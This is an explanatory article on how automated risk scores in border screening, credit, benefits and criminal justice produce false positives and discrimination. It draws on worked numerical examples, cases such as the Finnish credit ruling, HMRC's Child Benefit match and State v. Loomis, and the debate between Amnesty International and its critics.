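# False positives and over-generalisation in automated risk scoring for security and credit

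## What a risk score is and how it can wrong an innocent person

Automated risk scoring uses recorded data and a statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to do something harmful or costly, or to have done it already. This estimate is the person's *risk score*. Banks score loan applicants for the chance of default. Border agencies, police forces and benefit offices use similar scores to look for terrorists, offenders and fraudsters. Whoever runs the system picks a *threshold*, and the system *flags* every person whose score reaches it. A flag can lead to a few questions at an airport, a refused loan or a stopped benefit payment. Some flagged people are innocent, because they do not have the trait in question or would never have done what the model predicted. These people are called *false positives*.

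A high risk score is always bad for the person who has it, whereas a high consumer credit score is usually good.

### From record to decision

When a woman books a flight to the United States, her airline passes the booking record to US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System (ATS). ATS also holds border-crossing and vehicle-registration data, according to the legal website Just Security. It compares her booking with a set of rules, each describing a pattern that officials think deserves a closer look. Officials base these rules on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence, according to a *Privacy Impact Assessment* of the system. If her booking fits a pattern, ATS flags her. An officer then questions her, perhaps searches her bag, and decides what happens next.

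This account mentions no score, and the Department of Homeland Security, which is in charge of the border agency, denies that travellers are given one. Its *Privacy Act of 1974* (2010), a regulation on the system's records, states that ATS scores cargo but selects travellers by "threshold targeting rules". The difference matters little to the traveller, because a rule that either matches or does not match works like a score with two values and can also flag an innocent person.

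The European Union plans a similar check, called ETIAS, for visitors who need no visa. Staff at the EU border agency Frontex will set the risk indicators and the screening rules. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, software will run each application through several databases, a profiling tool and a watchlist, and officials in a member state will manually review any hit before they approve or refuse the application. ETIAS is not running yet. In September the immigration consultancy Newland Chase (2026) reported that a start in 2027 looked increasingly likely.

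A man applies for a car loan on his bank's website. Íslandsbanki's *Automated decision making*, a page for customers of the Icelandic bank, lists income, living expenses, payment history, assets and debts among the records used, along with public information and credit bureau data. Software turns these into a credit assessment, which determines whether he gets the loan. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model puts his chance of default at 8 per cent and the bank refuses anyone at 5 per cent or above. He is then refused automatically, with no officer reviewing the flag. If he would have repaid, he is a false positive. A customs officer who opens a flagged suitcase learns what was in it, but nobody will ever find out whether this man would have repaid, because the bank never lends him the money.

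### Counting the four outcomes

A person is either flagged or not, and either is or is not a real case, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for 1,000 people, again with invented figures.

| | Real cases | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed cases) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

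All the basic measures come out of these cells:

- The *base rate* is the share of the screened population who are real cases: 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags: 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of all innocent people whom the system flags: 95 out of 950, or 10 per cent.
- *Precision*, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are real cases: 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent.
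- The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate: 80 divided by 10, which is 8.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag separates real cases from innocent people. Before the system runs, the odds that a randomly chosen person is a real case are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Among flagged people, the odds are 40 to 95, or 8 to 19. The flag multiplies the odds by eight, which is its likelihood ratio, but a flagged person is still more likely to be innocent than not.

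People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the first is 10 per cent and the second is 70 per cent (95 out of 135). An agency could truthfully say that its system clears nine innocent people in ten, even though about seven in ten of the people it flags are innocent. The gap widens as real cases become rarer, which is why the base rate matters so much in the search for terrorists.

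Accuracy, the share of people whom the system sorts correctly, is a poor guide. Here it is 89.5 per cent (40 plus 855, out of 1,000), but a system that flagged nobody would score 95 per cent.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the operator raises it until the system flags only 25 of the real cases and 19 innocent people. Precision rises to about 57 per cent and the false positive rate falls to 2 per cent, but the system misses 25 real cases instead of 10. No threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

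*Calibration* measures the score itself rather than the flag. A score is well calibrated if, among people given a risk of x per cent, x per cent turn out to be cases. Among 100 people with a well-calibrated score of 30 per cent, 30 are cases and 70 are not. The score is accurate for the group, but because all 100 people have the same score, it cannot be used to identify the 70 who are not cases.

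### Over-generalisation and error

Those seventy people illustrate one of two different ways a system can wrong somebody. In *over-generalisation*, the records are correct and the pattern holds for the group on average, but not for this person. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, quoted in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, calls such patterns "statistically sound but nonuniversal generalizations". The chapter's example is a highly skilled driver who owns a bright red sports car and so gets the insurance quote that the average owner of such a car deserves.

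In July 2015 a man in his thirties in Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He had no record of missed payments, either with the company or in the national credit file. The company did not ask about his income. Without individual information, its scoring system used his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The system gave men fewer points than women because men default more often, and Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Nobody can prove that he would have repaid, because he never received the credit, but the company conceded that a score of this kind may differ significantly from the applicant's own profile.

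Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means treating a person by the average record of a group because information about the individual is missing or hard to get. It works through a *proxy*, a recorded trait that stands in for something unrecorded. Here, gender and language were proxies for the man's willingness and ability to pay.

*Error*, by contrast, means that the records, the match between them or the model is wrong. In 2025, for example, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, tried to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming Child Benefit. The Home Office matched claimants against airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then suspended 23,794 payments and asked the claimants to prove that they lived in the UK. This was a data match and not a risk score, but the flags worked in the same way. The National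 Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the faults. The airline data included people who had checked in or booked and then cancelled, so a trip that never happened could look like a departure. People had no recorded return if they flew out and came home by ferry or train, or if they left Northern Ireland by air and came back through Dublin and over the land border.

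By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 9,010 of the claimants (38 per cent) as ineligible and cleared 14,156 (59 per cent), and the remaining cases were still open. Precision, as defined in the table, was therefore around 38 per cent. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and so may have cleared some who were not entitled. If the match covered all of the roughly 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit, HMRC wrongly suspended only about 0.2 per cent of them, a very low false positive rate. Sensitivity is unknown, because nobody investigated the families the match did not flag.

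Sometimes accurate records are wrongly linked. Law & Crime, citing the Supreme Court's opinion, reported that the credit bureau TransUnion compared only consumers' first and last names with a US Treasury list of people companies may not do business with. One resulting alert reached a car dealer who was about to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. He and his wife bought the car that day in her name only, according to the court archive Oyez. The class that later sued TransUnion over such alerts had 8,185 members, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021).

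The two failures need different remedies. Checking a second identifier, such as a date of birth, would have cleared many of the people TransUnion marked, and checking payroll records cleared 5,327 of the Child Benefit claimants. The Finnish applicant's age, address, gender and language were all recorded correctly, so only further information about him, or a rule against deciding on those four facts alone, could have helped.

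### When a false positive becomes discrimination

A false positive wrongs the person flagged, but it becomes discrimination only when the errors, or the burdens that come with a flag, fall more heavily on a group that the law protects. Suppose the 950 innocent people in the table belong in equal numbers to two ethnic groups, and 70 of the 95 false positives come from one of them. The false positive rate is then about 15 per cent for that group and 5 per cent for the other. Statisticians and lawyers disagree about which measure should be equal across groups, most famously in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

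European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and Orwat gives the German wording in *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

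In the Finnish case, the score used gender, age and language as inputs, and in March 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of €100,000, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*. The applicant was a man who spoke the majority language. Kirsi Pimiä, the ombudsman who brought the case, said in a statement published by Equinet that it showed "anybody can be discriminated against". Eight years later, Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), found that some credit institutions had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality law.

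Indirect discrimination is harder to see, because the protected characteristic need not appear in the data. Orwat describes an electricity supplier in Belgium that refused customers from one postcode area because many people there paid late, so solvent residents could not get a contract either. A postcode rule looks neutral, but where an ethnic minority is concentrated in the area, the refusals fall mostly on that minority. Similarly, the Child Benefit match used a neutral rule about flights that harmed people in Northern Ireland more than people elsewhere in the UK.

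As Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a model can create a category that does not correlate with any protected characteristic. People in that category may be treated unfairly, and most discrimination statutes would give them no claim.

### Where the practice and its critics came from

Risk scoring began as actuarial work, much like an insurer's tables. From the 1950s, American lenders bought scorecards based on past borrowers' repayment records, including from the firm that William Fair and Earl Isaac founded in 1956. Traveller screening grew out of freight screening. The Automated Targeting System (ATS) started as a tool for finding suspicious cargo, and its passenger module was already running in 1999, according to Customs and Border Protection's *Privacy Impact Assessment*. After the attacks of 11 September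 2001, the US government widened passenger screening and began to collect telephone records in bulk to search for suspects' contacts. Criticism of risk scoring draws on the theory of statistical discrimination, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s using the labour market as their example. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, applied the theory to computerised decisions and argued in 2010 that some bias lies in the choice of goals a system serves. In 2016, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published a legal analysis on which much later work builds, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* introduced the subject to general readers.

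Barocas and Selbst traced unintended discrimination to particular choices by the people who build a model. Zuiderveen Borgesius summarises these choices as what to predict, how to label the past examples, how to collect them, which features to use, and which of those features act as proxies. Anyone judging a system can follow a similar order. They can first ask whether it is right to score people for this purpose at all, then what the model predicts and from which records, and how well its patterns hold for people who were not in its training data. Next they can ask how many innocent people it will flag at the chosen threshold, whether those mistakes fall more heavily on one group, who reviews and corrects them, and whether the law allows the result.

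## Whether a person may be judged by the record of a group

Every risk score compares a person with other people. The Finnish lender's score, for example, marked an applicant down for being a man and a Finnish speaker. Anyone building such a system must first decide whether it is acceptable to treat someone this way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* puts this question before any comparison between groups, because equal error rates do not justify a system that should not have been built.

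### What Phelps and Arrow described

Edmund Phelps set out the basic model of statistical discrimination in a three-page article in 1972. An employer wants to know how productive an applicant will be, but sees only a test score, which partly reflects luck. The best available estimate lies somewhere between the applicant's own score and the average of the applicant's group:

estimate = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

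Here r is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Suppose two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and one from a group that averages 50. If r is 0.5, the employer's estimates are 65 and 60, and the second applicant's is five points lower only because of the group average. If r is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. Better information about the individual reduces the effect of the group average but never quite eliminates it.

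An employer may judge two people with the same test score differently because of their groups, even if the groups have the same average ability. Suppose both average 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other. The employer would then estimate the ability of someone who scores 80 as 76 in the first group and 68 in the second. Able members of the second group lose because the test is less reliable for them, while its weaker members gain.

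The calculation involves no dislike of anyone. Kenneth Arrow, writing at about the same time, showed how an employer's belief about a group can become self-fulfilling. If employers expect little of a group and keep its members out of skilled jobs, those members have less reason to pay for training, and the group's average falls. Orwat, drawing on the German constitutional lawyer Gabriele Britz, describes the same effect among people who expect discrimination. An average can therefore be accurate even when the people who rely on it have partly caused it.

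### Schauer's defence of generalising

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that individual judgement, the alternative to judging someone by a group's record, also relies on generalisations. A customs officer who stops a sweating traveller relies on a belief about people who sweat at customs. A jury trusts an eyewitness because eyewitnesses in that position are usually right. An airline could replace a fixed retirement age for pilots with medical tests, but a doctor who grounds a pilot after a heart test is still judging him by what happened to earlier patients with the same result. The test is probably a better generalisation than the age limit because it is more specific.

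Schauer therefore thought we should ask which generalisations are sound. One based on star signs is unsound because it has no statistical support. Even a well-supported generalisation may be too crude if a better test is readily available. He also accepted that it can be wrong to use a sound generalisation. Discussing airport screening, he argued that officials tend to give ethnicity more weight than the evidence warrants, which is a reason to exclude it even where it has some predictive value.

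Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, compares a bank to someone whom dogs have bitten several times. That person expects to be bitten again, and a bank that has seen more payment trouble among people with several credit cards expects more of it from the next such applicant. Hinsch does not think such inferences are wrong in themselves, but he says they always miss some real cases and catch some innocent people.

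### The person who does not fit

Britz called the wrong done to those innocent people "injustice by generalisation". Her example is an age limit for a job. Most people above the limit may no longer be able to do the job, but the limit also excludes the person who still can. That person has done nothing to deserve exclusion and is shut out because of a fact about others.

Schauer could answer that any rule does this. Britz's second complaint is harder to answer that way. People can normally influence how others see them, for example by explaining a gap in their employment or bringing a letter from a landlord. German constitutional law protects this as part of the free development of personality. A score takes the opportunity away, because the decision-maker has a ready-made picture of the person before that person has said anything. Orwat adds that the picture may come largely from other people's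 earlier ratings of other people.

Automation makes this worse when a form has no place for unexpected facts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American system that decided how much home care ill people should receive, partly by asking whether they had any foot problems. An assessor recorded that one applicant had none because the applicant was an amputee. Any human reader would have seen that this was absurd, but the software had no field for the amputation.

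Neither Britz nor Orwat concludes that all statistical differentiation is forbidden. Orwat asks for a proportionality test in each setting, which would consider how accurate the method is, whether it uses group data or the individual's own behaviour, whether anyone knows the cause behind the correlation, and what the person stands to lose. On this view, a prison sentence needs far more justification than a badly aimed advertisement. Orwat also lists reasons to give up a generalisation even when it is profitable, for instance when it denies members of a disadvantaged group the jobs or loans they need to stop being disadvantaged.

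### One person, many groups

Each person belongs to many groups, not just one as the argument has assumed so far, and the estimated risk depends on which group is chosen. Suppose a 24-year-old nurse lives in a poor district and holds three credit cards. The loan default rate might be 2 per cent among nurses, 7 per cent among people in her district, 9 per cent among borrowers under 25 and 12 per cent among people with more than two cards. All four figures may be correct for their groups without any of them being her own risk.

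Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out some bad choices, but narrower classes contain fewer people, and eventually only the woman being assessed. The bank may have lent to only eleven young nurses with three cards in that district, one of whom defaulted, and a rate of one in eleven is almost worthless as evidence.

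A statistical model can score a person even when few others share all her traits, because it estimates what each trait contributes from everybody who has it. Somebody still has to choose which traits to include. Two models can both be well calibrated and give the same woman different scores, because each compares her with different people. Adding traits usually helps the person who does not fit her group's pattern, but Hinsch points out that it does not remove the original grievance. If women leave senior careers earlier than men on average, an employer's model may take account of an ambitious woman's education and work record and still lower her score because of her sex.

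The choice of class affected how long Charles Shonubi would spend in prison. In 1991 officers at New York's JFK airport caught him with 427.4 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The trial judge estimated the earlier loads from records of other Nigerians caught swallowing heroin at the same airport. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked in a 2001 article why that was the right class. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector smuggles no heroin. The appeal court rejected the estimate and required "specific evidence" about Shonubi's own trips.

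### Why courts distrust bare statistics

Judges demand evidence about the individual even when the statistics are beyond dispute. The standard illustration is a rodeo that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined in 1977. A thousand people are in the seats, but only 499 paid, and no tickets were issued. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. There is a 50.1 per cent chance that he didn't pay, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet almost everyone thinks he should win, because the same evidence would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

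A higher probability alone would not remove the discomfort, which remains even if only ten people paid. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained this by arguing that good legal evidence is *sensitive* to the truth, meaning that the evidence would probably have been different had the defendant not done it. An eyewitness who said she saw the man climb the fence would probably not have said so if the man had bought admission, but the count of seats and payments would have been almost the same whatever he did.

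They then explained why courts should care. If courts held people liable on bare statistics, a spectator deciding whether to pay would know that his choice hardly affected his chance of losing a lawsuit, so the law would give him little reason to pay. The account is also consistent with courts accepting DNA matches. Although the strength of a match comes from population frequencies, an innocent person's sample would very probably not have matched.

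The test distinguishes between the inputs to a risk score. A record of missed payments is sensitive to how the borrower behaved, whereas the borrower's first language would be the same either way. The test fits less well when a score predicts something, because a default next year cannot have left a trace today. At most, a lender can have evidence of habits or circumstances that might lead to one. A flag is also not always a finding of guilt. A court that would never convict someone on a profile may still allow an officer to open a suitcase because of one, and much of the argument over risk scoring concerns decisions that fall between a search and a conviction.

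### A sentence and a score: *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether an offender goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

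Loomis appealed, partly on the ground that a score built on group data had denied him an individual sentence. A defence expert testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared him with a population from Wisconsin, New York or California, an example of the reference-class problem. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and does not predict the likelihood that he in particular will reoffend. It still upheld the sentence, ruling that using the score did not violate due process as long as it was not the determinative factor. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

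According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the ruling still lets judges consider the score when they look for prison-bound offenders to divert elsewhere, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the terms of probation. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings that the developer keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high, and that it needs constant re-norming as populations change.

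This may do little to protect a defendant. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely (*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*). If a judge may weigh the score at all, it will matter most in close cases, where whatever tips the balance determines the result. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and correct any mistakes, but he had no comparable way to dispute what other people with similar answers had gone on to do.

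### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects this kind of compromise in law enforcement, migration and social security. It calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in these areas, whether the system learns from data or follows hand-written rules, and even when an official makes the final decision.

Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule when there is no concrete suspicion about them as individuals. This excludes a description of a suspect and a tax office's query about a return that disagrees with the employer's figures, though Amnesty wants checks like the tax office's tested for indirect discrimination. It makes a similar distinction within fraud detection. A card company compares a purchase with the cardholder's own habits, but a benefits agency that looks for "anomalies" tends to compare a household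 with an administrative norm, and so picks out people who live differently from the majority.

Amnesty's main argument is that profiling discriminates by design. Insecure work, informal housing and earlier contact with the police are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, largely because of past discrimination. A profile that uses these factors will therefore select more people from the groups that have already suffered discrimination, even if nobody records ethnicity. Deleting the obvious proxies does not help, because many other details in a person's records also correlate with ethnicity. Under human rights law the state must then justify the difference in treatment, and Amnesty argues that it cannot. In its view, a correlation shows nothing about whether a given person has broken a rule unless someone has established a cause, and states have produced little evidence that profiling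 reduces crime or fraud.

Its other argument is about the individual, and is close to Britz's. A profile that works to some degree for a group will still be wrong about many of its members, and the state treats those people as "de facto suspects" from the moment it selects them. Human review comes too late to undo that. Selection also produces misleading evidence for the profile. If officials investigate everyone with high healthcare costs, they will find more violations among the chronically ill than among people they don't investigate, and the records will seem to link illness to fraud.

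Amnesty's alternative is to investigate people on individual evidence and otherwise select them at random. A Dutch state committee on discrimination and racism also recommended random selection in May 2026.

A profile used by DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, found improper claims in 28 to 39 per cent of the students it selected, against 3.6 to 3.8 per cent in a random sample. Amnesty objects that the profile was wrong about more than six in ten of the students it selected, and that comparing it with random checks ignores who those students were. The education ministry itself eventually concluded that the system discriminated. Random checks would spread the burden evenly and attach no suspicion to anyone, but they would subject many more innocent people to investigation. If the rates held as the number of checks grew, finding 100 improper claims at random would mean investigating about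 2,600 honest students, at least ten times the 160 to 260 or so who would be investigated using the profile.

### The replies: accuracy, proportion and audit

Hinsch thinks discrimination is wrong when it imposes an unreasonable burden, and that a list of forbidden traits or a ban on all group inference misses this. A score can impose such a burden in two ways. It may predict less accurately for some groups, whose members then run a higher risk of being flagged by mistake. (His formal criterion is equal predictive value, one of several that statisticians have proposed.) Or it may predict equally well for every group and still burden people too heavily. A poor rating for moving often hurts a low-paid worker far more than a well-paid professional, and Hinsch wants the burden to be reasonable for the worst-off as well as on average. He adds that hiding a trait can harm the people this is meant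 to protect. Women seem, on some evidence, to be better credit risks than men, and a lender that ignores sex cannot take this into account.

Part of Hinsch's argument supports Amnesty more than he may intend. He says that a single biased employer does not create the specific wrong of discrimination, because a woman it rejects can apply elsewhere, and that the harm comes when nearly every employer rejects her. Travellers and benefit claimants cannot go to another border agency or benefits office. By Hinsch's standard, then, the state should need a better justification than a bank does, unless most banks buy the same score.

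Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a human official. Someone who suspects an official of discriminating has little to examine, because officials may lie about their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can inspect the training data, the stated objective and the list of inputs, then alter an applicant's recorded sex or address and see whether the score changes. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, also expects explicit programs to be easier to monitor than intuition, at least in principle.

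Kleinberg and his co-authors made their claim conditional on rules that require builders to keep records and open them to scrutiny, but Loomis could not learn how COMPAS weighed his answers because its developer treated that as a trade secret. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* objects to comparing a model with a single official. Lenders and benefit offices seldom left decisions to one person's hunch. They used written procedures, gave reasons and heard challenges because individuals are biased and their reasoning is hard to inspect. A model that replaces such an office has to match those protections, so it is not enough for the model to be easier to inspect than one official's mind.

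### Where the sides part

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither camp defends a score that predicts badly or proposes to stop generalising. Amnesty International itself repeats the remark that it is "hard to imagine government functioning" without statistical generalisations. The tax query it allows relies on the generalisation that mismatched figures usually mean a mistake.

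The disagreement is partly factual. Amnesty reads the research as showing that crime and benefit fraud are close to unpredictable for individuals, while Hinsch's argument needs scores that work reasonably well. Better evidence could change minds on that point, but some disagreement would remain. Suppose a benefits agency had a score that was equally accurate for every group, and a flag led only to a short, polite interview. Hinsch would find the procedure fair and the burden small, and would ask only whether the overall result was just. Amnesty would still object that people were being called in because of what others had done. Hinsch holds that a person has a claim to the same risk of error as everyone else, whereas Amnesty, and Britz in a milder form, hold that the state should have some reason to suspect that person in particular.

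Kleinberg et al. compare the algorithm with an official's discretion, whereas Amnesty compares it with a lottery. An agency choosing whose claim or suitcase to check could use either. A lender cannot reasonably hand out loans by lot, and Amnesty's proposed ban does not cover banks. A bank that stopped scoring would return to the judgement of its loan officers, who also generalise and keep poorer records of how they do it.

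## Choosing what to predict and which records to learn from

An agency or lender needs past examples to build a model that scores people. Each example has a *label* showing whether that person turned out to be a case. The outcome the model predicts is its *target*. Nobody keeps a register of all crimes, attempted frauds or dishonest borrowers. Police forces record arrests, benefit offices record the mistakes they find, and banks record missed payments, so the target is nearly always a proxy for what the agency or lender wants to know.

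### Choosing the target

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the US tax authority, the IRS, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not know taxpayers' race. They used data from about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. For this group, the IRS mostly looked for overclaimed credits. When the researchers simulated targeting total unpaid tax from any source instead, Black claimants were audited less often than other claimants.

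This is because the people who left the largest sums off their returns had business income, and hid so much of it that they seemed poor enough for the credit. They were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often broke the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim. Either target is a reasonable way to define "non-compliance". Auditing business income costs more per case, but in the simulation it uncovered more unpaid tax.

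Fraud is also hard to label because it depends on intent. According to Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims but used as its label any claim containing an inaccuracy. The Dutch tax authority did much the same from 2013. Amnesty International reports that the authority's model gave an application a higher score the more it resembled earlier applications that officials had classed as incorrect. A parent who had misread a form was therefore treated as an example of a fraudster. Credit card fraud is easier to label because the bank can ring the cardholder and ask whether the purchase was genuine.

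Loan default is also fairly easy to label. A lender sees every payment on its loans and can count a loan as bad after, say, three months of missed payments. The label does not distinguish a borrower who lost her job from one who never meant to repay. That hardly matters to a lender that only wants to predict repayment, but it matters a good deal if someone later treats the score as a measure of honesty.

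### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 adults, and 100 adults in each carry illegal drugs. Police search 400 adults at random in the northern district and 100 in the southern one, and find the drugs on every carrier they search.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Adults carrying drugs | 100 | 100 |
| Adults searched | 400 | 100 |
| Offenders found | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded rate | 4% | 1% |
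| Offenders labelled innocent | 60 | 90 |

A model trained on these records will rate a northerner as four times as risky as a southerner, although the two are equally likely to be carrying drugs. Testing it on next year's records will not reveal the mistake if the patrols stay the same, because those records will have the same skew. The model's scores may even be well calibrated as probabilities of being caught, rather than of carrying drugs. Dividing the number of offenders found by the number of people searched gives the correct rate, 10 per cent in both districts. This works only if the police record searches that find nothing and choose people to search at random, and they seldom choose at random.

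Such gaps also occur in real data. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone location data to measure how fast drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft were going in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. Using tickets as the label for dangerous driving would build that difference into the score.

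Using crimes reported by victims instead of those discovered by officers still leaves bias in the records. The head of PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to American police forces, argued that victims' reports keep its predictions unbiased. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) challenged this with federal survey figures. Victims reported only 40 per cent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims of violence were less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 per cent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Recorded crime therefore over-represents poorer districts even before officers make any choices.

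Some police records are false or come from unlawful policing. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford studied thirteen American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful practices. Their term "dirty data" covers false arrests, planted evidence and crime figures that officers had manipulated. In Chicago, the researchers found a direct overlap between records from the unlawful period and the data in the city's predictive system. In other places, the police had disclosed too little to show whether there was an overlap. A builder cannot simply delete the bad entries, because a false arrest looks like any other arrest in the database.

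### Outcomes that nobody sees

The decision often determines which outcomes become known. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge releases him, a tax office learns of hidden income only if it audits the return, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The public COMPAS data, as Coston points out, leave out defendants whom judges detained, although the score is meant for all defendants.

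Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and accepts 700, and 28 of those borrowers default, a rate of 4 per cent. The bank has no outcomes for the 300 people it refused. The default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 2.8 per cent, if all 300 would have repaid, to 32.8 per cent, if none would have. The bank cannot tell from its own records where in that range the rate falls.

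Lenders use a family of methods called *reject inference* to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, assuming that they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar files. That assumption may be wrong. Refused applicants were riskier than their files suggest if loan officers had good reasons for refusing them that they never wrote down, and safer if the officers were prejudiced. A lender can also look up whether the people it refused later repaid a loan from another lender, though this leaves out anyone whom every lender refused. The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants below the usual standard and accept the losses.

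Courts cannot release dangerous defendants at random, but judges differ in strictness and cases often reach them more or less by chance. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang used these differences in a 2018 study. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, cites their finding that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. The method gives outcomes only for defendants about whom judges disagree, so it leaves out those whom every judge would detain.

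### Feedback loops

The problem gets worse when this year's decisions produce next year's labels. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this in Oakland, California, using an algorithm that PredPol's founders had published. Each crime temporarily raises the algorithm's predicted rate of further crimes nearby, and the police send patrols to the places with the highest predicted rates. The algorithm scores places, but the arrests that follow go into records that other systems use to score people.

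Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. They also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with census data. By that estimate, drug use was spread across much of the city. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reported that the police records held about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, both poor and largely non-white areas, as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers to Black neighbourhoods at roughly twice the rate of white ones, according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020). When the simulated patrols found extra crime in the places they visited, the algorithm recommended those places more and more.

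Critics replied that PredPol was not used for drug crime, so the study described something that was not happening. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She explained that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys provide an independent measure of drug use, while no such measure exists for burglary. She said their argument applied to any model built on records that reflect where the police look. She also defended the assumption that people commit drug offences near home, since about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession and most drug use happens indoors. She added that the feedback loop does not depend on this assumption.

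Later reporting weakened the factual part of the objection. Reporters found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server, and The Markup identified four places that had used the software to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. The company said it advised clients against this but left the choice to them, though Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such advice.

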